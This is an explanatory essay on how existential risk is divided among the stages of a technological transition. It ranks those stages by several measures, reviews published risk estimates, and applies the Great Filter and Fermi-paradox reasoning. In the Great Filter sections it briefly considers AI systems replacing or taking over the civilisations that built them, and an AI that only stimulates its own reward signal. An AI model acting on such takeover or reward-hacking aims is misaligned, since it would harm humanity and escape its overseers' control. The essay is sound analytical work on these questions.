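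The risk also depends on how many inventions remain. If 1,000 important inventions remain and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fatal, the total risk is 9.5%. If the inventions never run out and the chance never shrinks, disaster is certain. Technological maturity would more or less end invention, because a mature civilisation has by definition invented nearly everything useful. A society that is posthuman only through long life or higher intelligence would still have most inventions ahead of it, and would probably make them faster than we do.

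*On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2PM, 2026) quotes a passage from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 revision saying that faster growth raises the transition risk if the danger rises more than in proportion to the number of experiments under way. The pace with the lowest total risk would then be limited, but still above zero as long as any state risk remained.

Bostrom's hypothesis is compatible with an end to the time of perils, but it implies that this would require much stronger policing and global government, because wealth and ordinary caution would not be enough. The last item on Shulman's list, AI police that enforce treaties for billions of years, is similar. Shulman counts it as a reason to expect safety, while Bostrom acknowledges that the same powers of surveillance and control could support a permanent tyranny.

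## Can estimates or the absence of visible aliens show which stage is worst?

People who agree about how far the risk will fall after the transition could still disagree about which stage is worst, because danger can be measured in more than one way. Published estimates of existential risk might help to rank the stages. The fact that nobody has seen another civilisation in space might also help, since we would see none if civilisations nearly always died at a particular stage.

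### Three measures of danger

A stage's hazard rate is one measure of its danger. Another is its total probability, the chance, as seen from today, that an existential catastrophe happens during the stage. This depends on the hazard rate, how long the stage lasts and the chance of reaching it. A third measure is expected loss, which multiplies the probability of each catastrophe by the value of the future it would destroy.

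For illustration, suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 3% a century for two centuries, then 10% once at the threshold, and then 0.1% a century for 1,000 centuries. The chance of a catastrophe in the first two centuries is 5.9% (1 − 0.97²). Humanity has a 94.1% chance of reaching the threshold, so the chance of a catastrophe there is 9.4% (0.941 × 0.10). Humanity has an 84.7% chance of reaching the later period and, if it does, a 63.2% chance of a catastrophe during those 1,000 centuries (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The overall chance of a catastrophe in the later period is 53.5% (0.847 × 0.632).

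The threshold is the worst stage by hazard rate. The later period is much the worst by total probability, even though each of its centuries is only a thirtieth as dangerous as each of the first two. The ranking by total probability changes if the later risk is lower or the first stage is longer:

| Illustration | Before | Threshold | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 5.9% | 9.4% | **53.5%** |
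| Later risk is one in a million a century | 5.9% | **9.4%** | 0.08% |
| The same, and the first stage lasts ten centuries | **26.3%** | 7.4% | 0.07% |

The threshold has the highest hazard rate in all three rows, but only if it is short. If its 10% risk were spread over four centuries, the rate would be 2.6% a century, slightly below the rate in the first stage.

To compare expected losses, suppose that every century is worth the same and that the future would end after the 1,000 later centuries even without a catastrophe. A catastrophe at the threshold would eliminate all 1,000. With the starting figures, one in the later period would eliminate about 580 on average, because people would already have lived through the rest. The expected loss is then about 59 centuries before the threshold, 94 at the threshold and 312 after it. But if the later risk were 0.015% a century, the threshold would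 have the higher expected loss (94 centuries, against 61) even though a catastrophe would be more likely in the later period (11.8%, against 9.4%).

Centuries may not be equally valuable, since a later one might contain far more people. Ćirković, in *Forecast for the Next Eon*, measures a civilisation by its total number of observer-moments, which are short stretches of somebody's experience:

Θ = ∫ *N*(*t*) ⟨*σ*(*t*)⟩ d*t*,

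where *N* is the number of observers at time *t* and ⟨*σ*⟩ is the average density of their moments. Counting moments instead of people gives proper weight to a small population of immortals. Ćirković assumes that the largest possible number of observers is proportional to the energy a civilisation can use. A catastrophe just before humanity spread between the stars would then cost vastly more than one that came after its descendants had used up most of the energy within reach.

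He proposes that an intelligent community would try to maximise this total, but concedes that the idea is highly uncertain. The total is also a poor measure of some existential catastrophes. A permanent tyranny with trillions of subjects would not reduce the number of observer-moments, and a miserable future would score as highly as a happy one of the same size.

### What the published estimates cover

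People can estimate existential risk directly, by giving each kind of disaster a probability, or indirectly, from general facts about humanity's situation. In 2002, Bostrom considered both kinds of evidence and put the risk at no less than 25%, though he said the best estimate might be considerably higher. The figure, which he called a subjective opinion, has no end date and so covers every stage, but he did not divide it between them.

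Bostrom's indirect arguments are mostly too general to show how the risk is divided among the stages. One of them, the Doomsday argument, asks people to reason as if they were random samples from everyone who will ever live. Suppose the total will be either 100 billion or 10¹⁸, and someone learns that she is roughly the 60-billionth person to be born. She is ten million times more likely to have that position if the total is 100 billion, so she should become much more confident in the smaller total, which would normally mean that humanity will end soon. Bostrom thinks the argument may be sound in theory but that humanity doesn't meet some of the conditions for applying it. Even if it worked, it wouldn't show at which stage a disaster would happen, or that one would happen at all. As Ćirković notes, the total could also stay low because people became immortal and the population stopped growing.

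Bostrom's simulation argument bears more directly on the stages. He argues that anyone who does not believe they are living in a computer simulation must accept either that humanity will almost certainly never become posthuman, or that almost no posthuman civilisation contains anyone who runs large numbers of simulations of its ancestors. He infers that a posthuman world is less likely to contain many free, wealthy individuals with human-like motives. The argument could mean that most civilisations fail early or that most posthuman ones lose their freedom. But posthumans might have no interest in simulating their ancestors, which would not be a catastrophe.

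Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 covers only about a century, but he gave a separate figure for each cause. His figure for AI is 1 in 10, and the others add up to about 9%. If AI is the main danger at the threshold, and the other causes mostly belong to the years before it, then the two stages are almost equally dangerous this century by Ord's figures.

However, Ord's figure for AI combines the chance that superintelligence arrives this century with the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. If superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving this century, a 10% overall risk would imply a 20% risk at the threshold. The figure also allows for the effort he expects people to put into making AI safe. McAleese thinks the risk would probably be far higher without that effort.

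Surveys can avoid estimating whether human-level machines will arrive by asking what would happen if they did. McAleese cites a 2014 survey in which experts on average gave such machines an 18% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. In a later survey, the median expert gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance. The first figure may be higher partly because it is an average, which a few very high answers can raise without changing the median. These surveys are the most direct estimates of the danger when machines reach human level, but they are old, and the experts were judging machines very unlike today's.

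The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The experts and superforecasters made their own forecasts, discussed them within their own group, and then debated them with people from the other group, and they could revise their answers at each step. The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, and sometimes for predicting other participants' answers, but it had no practical way to reward a correct prediction of extinction.

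Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. The two groups also disagreed more about worse disasters. On biological dangers, Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual risk of death 20 times as high as the superforecasters' do, compared with a 140-fold gap on extinction.

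By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it wanted to know whether people who are accurate about the near future also forecast existential risk differently. The two groups had been equally accurate overall, so their short-term records give no reason to prefer either group's long-term forecasts. Both had underestimated progress in AI. If AI continues to advance faster than they expected, more of the danger of the threshold could fall before 2100.

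| Estimate | Method | Result | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | One person's judgement | At least 25%, with no end date | All |
| Expert survey, 2014 | Average answer | 18% if machines reach human level | Mainly the threshold |
| Ord, 2020 | One person's judgement of each cause | 1 in 6 within a century | Before, and the threshold if it comes in time |
| Tournament, 2022 | Median forecasts after debate | Experts much more pessimistic than superforecasters | Up to 2100 on the longest questions |

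Estimates that stop at 2100 are little help in judging a posthuman period that might last 100,000 years or more. If Ord is right about this century and humanity then faces a constant risk for 1,000 centuries, the later period would carry less total risk than this century only if its risk were below about 1 in 4,500 per century. Ord expects the present period of high risk to last no more than a few centuries, but his figures for this century are not evidence either way.

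### The Great Filter

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 where all the aliens were. The universe contains so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life at each one should have produced many civilisations, yet nobody has found any. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, turned this puzzle into a warning about the future. He listed the steps from dead matter to a civilisation that anyone could see from far away:

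1. a suitable star system;
2. something that can reproduce, such as RNA;
3. simple single-celled life;
4. complex single-celled life;
5. sexual reproduction;
6. many-celled life;
7. tool-using animals with big brains;
8. humanity's present position;
9. a rapid expansion through space.

Dead matter has apparently never developed into a civilisation that spread visibly through space, so at least one step along the way must be extremely improbable. The Great Filter is whatever step, or combination of steps, prevents this. Hanson refers to a billion trillion stars. If one star in a billion had produced a civilisation like ours, there would have been about a trillion of them, and almost none could have gone on to spread visibly. If only one star in a billion trillion produces such a civilisation, that rarity is enough to explain why we see no aliens.

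The argument assumes that some civilisations would spread if they could. Hanson points out that life on Earth has filled every niche it could reach, and that only a few individuals need to try to expand. When imperial China gave up exploration for a time, Europeans explored instead. Even people who cared only about virtual reality would want more matter and energy for their computers. He also expects settlers to make visible changes, such as surrounding stars with solar collectors.

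If the filter is behind us, humanity was extraordinarily lucky to get this far, and the remaining steps may be easy. If it is ahead, humanity will almost certainly fail to spread. Hanson thinks finding extraterrestrials would probably be bad news, because the easier it was to reach our stage, the harder the remaining steps must be. Bostrom agrees and adds that finding fossils of complex life on another planet would be especially depressing.

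Hanson looked for signs of hard steps in the Earth's past by comparing evolution to picking five locks by trial and error within an hour. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so hardly anyone would open them all. But the few who did would average 0.20 hours on the third lock and 0.24 on each of the last two. When every step is completed in time, the hard ones take about the same time on average, even if some are much harder than others.

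The fossil record has about five intervals between major changes, which he considers roughly equal, although they range from half a billion years or less to two billion. This fits a history with several hard steps. But by the same reasoning, the timing cannot show how hard those steps were, or therefore how much of the filter humanity has already passed. Some of the changes may also have had to wait for environmental changes, such as the slow build-up of oxygen.

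If the filter lies ahead, Hanson recommends protecting ecosystems, taking great care with physics experiments and building sealed refuges. But Carl Shulman has pointed out that if nearly every civilisation fails, the precautions most civilisations would think of must nearly always fail too. Learning about the Great Filter would therefore not be enough to make humanity an exception.

### What each kind of disaster would leave in the sky

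A filter before the threshold would explain the silence well, because we could not see a distant civilisation that collapsed at about our level. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that intelligent species cannot sustain exponential growth. A species that did sustain it would need only 1 to 100 million years to spread through the galaxy, whose thin disk is about 10 billion years old. But even without exponential growth, a species could expand slowly and still cross the galaxy in the time available.

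Any explanation of this kind also has to apply to almost every civilisation. As Sandberg, Drexler and Ord point out in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), the puzzle would remain even if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, since 10,000 out of a million would be left.

Dougan (2026), in *The Great Filter hypothesis*, proposes depopulation as the filter. Intelligent species invent contraception, have too few children and die out, and their machines stop working soon afterwards. He infers from the absence of visible aliens that machines never become conscious, since conscious ones would have colonised the galaxy. This does not follow, because a probe would no more need to be conscious to copy itself than a bacterium does. Depopulation would also have to affect every group within every intelligent species, but any group that kept having children would make up a growing share of the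 population.

AI is the obvious candidate for a great filter at the threshold. Garrett proposes in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that AI may destroy civilisations before they are securely established on more than one planet. But the AI itself would survive. If it could replace its makers, it could probably also build spacecraft, and gathering resources would help it with almost any goal. Hanson has remarked that a hostile superintelligence cannot explain the absence of visible aliens, because it ought to be visible itself.

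Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, argues that the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less confident they should be that hostile AI is the main danger. Someone who is confident that AI is the main danger should conclude that most of the filter is behind us. If AI had replaced its makers in 900,000 civilisations, and only one in a thousand of those AIs had spread widely, there would be 900 expanding AIs to see. Sandberg and colleagues cite a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight.

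None of this shows that AI is safe. Lewis allows that intelligent life might be almost impossibly rare and still have only a one-in-ten chance of surviving its own AI. The absence of visible aliens counts against AI as an explanation for billions of missing civilisations, but it gives very little evidence about what would happen to a civilisation that already exists.

An AI might also spread without anyone seeing it. The discussion *What if post-singularity civilizations expand at the speed of light?* considers AIs that expand so fast that they arrive almost as soon as their light does. If an AI set out from a billion light years away at 99% of the speed of light, people on Earth could see it coming for only about 10 million years. At half the speed of light, they would have a billion years. Very fast expansion could hide most AIs from view, but if they were common, it would be surprising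 that none had already reached Earth, although if one had, nobody would be here to observe it.

The same discussion raises the possibility of an AI that has no use for distant resources, such as one that only wants to stimulate its own reward signal. This could explain the absence of visible aliens only if nearly all alien AIs were like this, which is harder to imagine than a few because different species would have built them for different purposes.

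*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts Popov's suggestion that AI advisers might talk civilisations out of expanding for prestige or romance. But it argues that a civilisation with AI and self-running industry would still have good reasons to send out small probes, archives and seeds for new settlements. If these were too small for us to notice, many civilisations could have survived the threshold without our seeing them, and the silence would not be evidence of a filter there.

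In most of the simulations in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), AI already dominates the Milky Way. The paper suggests that we haven't heard from it because it ignores biological life or studies it from a distance. This might explain why no AI has contacted us, but not why the stars look untouched, since an AI that ignored humans could still build things we would see.

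Disasters after the threshold explain the silence only if they strike before a civilisation has spread far. Hanson expects that once settlements were too widespread for any single disaster to destroy, others would soon resettle the places that failed. A civilisation whose machines kept expanding after everything valuable had gone would also remain visible. A civilisation whose world government kept everyone at home would not be visible, so a permanent tyranny on one planet is a better candidate explanation than a slow decline across a galaxy. Nobody can learn from the silence how dangerous life is for a civilisation that has settled many stars, because nobody has observed one.

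### Why the silence may need no filter ahead

Sandberg and colleagues argue that there is no paradox to explain. Estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy usually use the Drake equation:

*N* = *R*\* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*꜀ × *L*.

The Drake equation multiplies the number of stars formed each year by the fraction with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the fraction of those planets where life appears, the fraction of those where intelligence develops, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, and the number of years they stay detectable. Most people who use it choose a single best guess for each factor, as if they knew the values exactly.

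A simple example shows why this is a mistake. Suppose the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If all nine are set to the middle value of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is equally likely to take any value in its range, the probability of an empty galaxy is 21%, because several factors may be low at once.

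The real uncertainties are much larger, especially about how life begins. Nobody knows how often the right chemical reactions occur, or whether they need special conditions found in only a tiny part of a planet. Sandberg and colleagues put the uncertainty about how often life begins at 200 orders of magnitude or more. With this uncertainty included, they calculated an average of 27 million civilisations in a galaxy like ours but a median of 0.32. The average is high because a few possibilities involve enormous numbers of civilisations. They found a 52% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that it is alone in the observable universe, before considering that nobody has seen any aliens.

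The range of 200 orders of magnitude is a judgement, and someone who knew more about the origin of life might narrow it. But the result doesn't depend only on the paper's own estimates. When "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" combined values at random from earlier publications, it still found a 30% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that it is alone in the observable universe. With the most optimistic published values for every factor except the origin of life, the chances were 41% and 32%.

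When they took the silence into account, the chance of being alone in the galaxy rose to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on which observations they included. Searches of nearby stars for signals raised it least, and the absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy raised it most. The silence reduced their median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and about 10³⁷, but it reduced the median time for which civilisations stay detectable by a factor of about two at most. When several factors could explain an observation, the estimate of the most uncertain one usually changes most. The silence is therefore mainly evidence that life is rare, and only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out.

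This removes a reason for pessimism but doesn't justify optimism, because humanity could be alone in the universe and still have a high chance of destroying itself. A low value for the last factor, *L*, also wouldn't show when civilisations collapse. They might stop being detectable because of a nuclear war, an AI takeover or a decline long afterwards, or because they switched to technology that is harder to detect.

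The conclusion would change if scientists could narrow the uncertainty about the past steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude. Finding life elsewhere in the solar system that had clearly begun independently of life on Earth might narrow it considerably. Complex cells or intelligence might still be the rare step, but some of the improbability would probably move to the steps ahead. The most likely explanations would then be disasters that leave nothing to see, such as a war or plague that kills everyone or a regime that never lets anyone leave.
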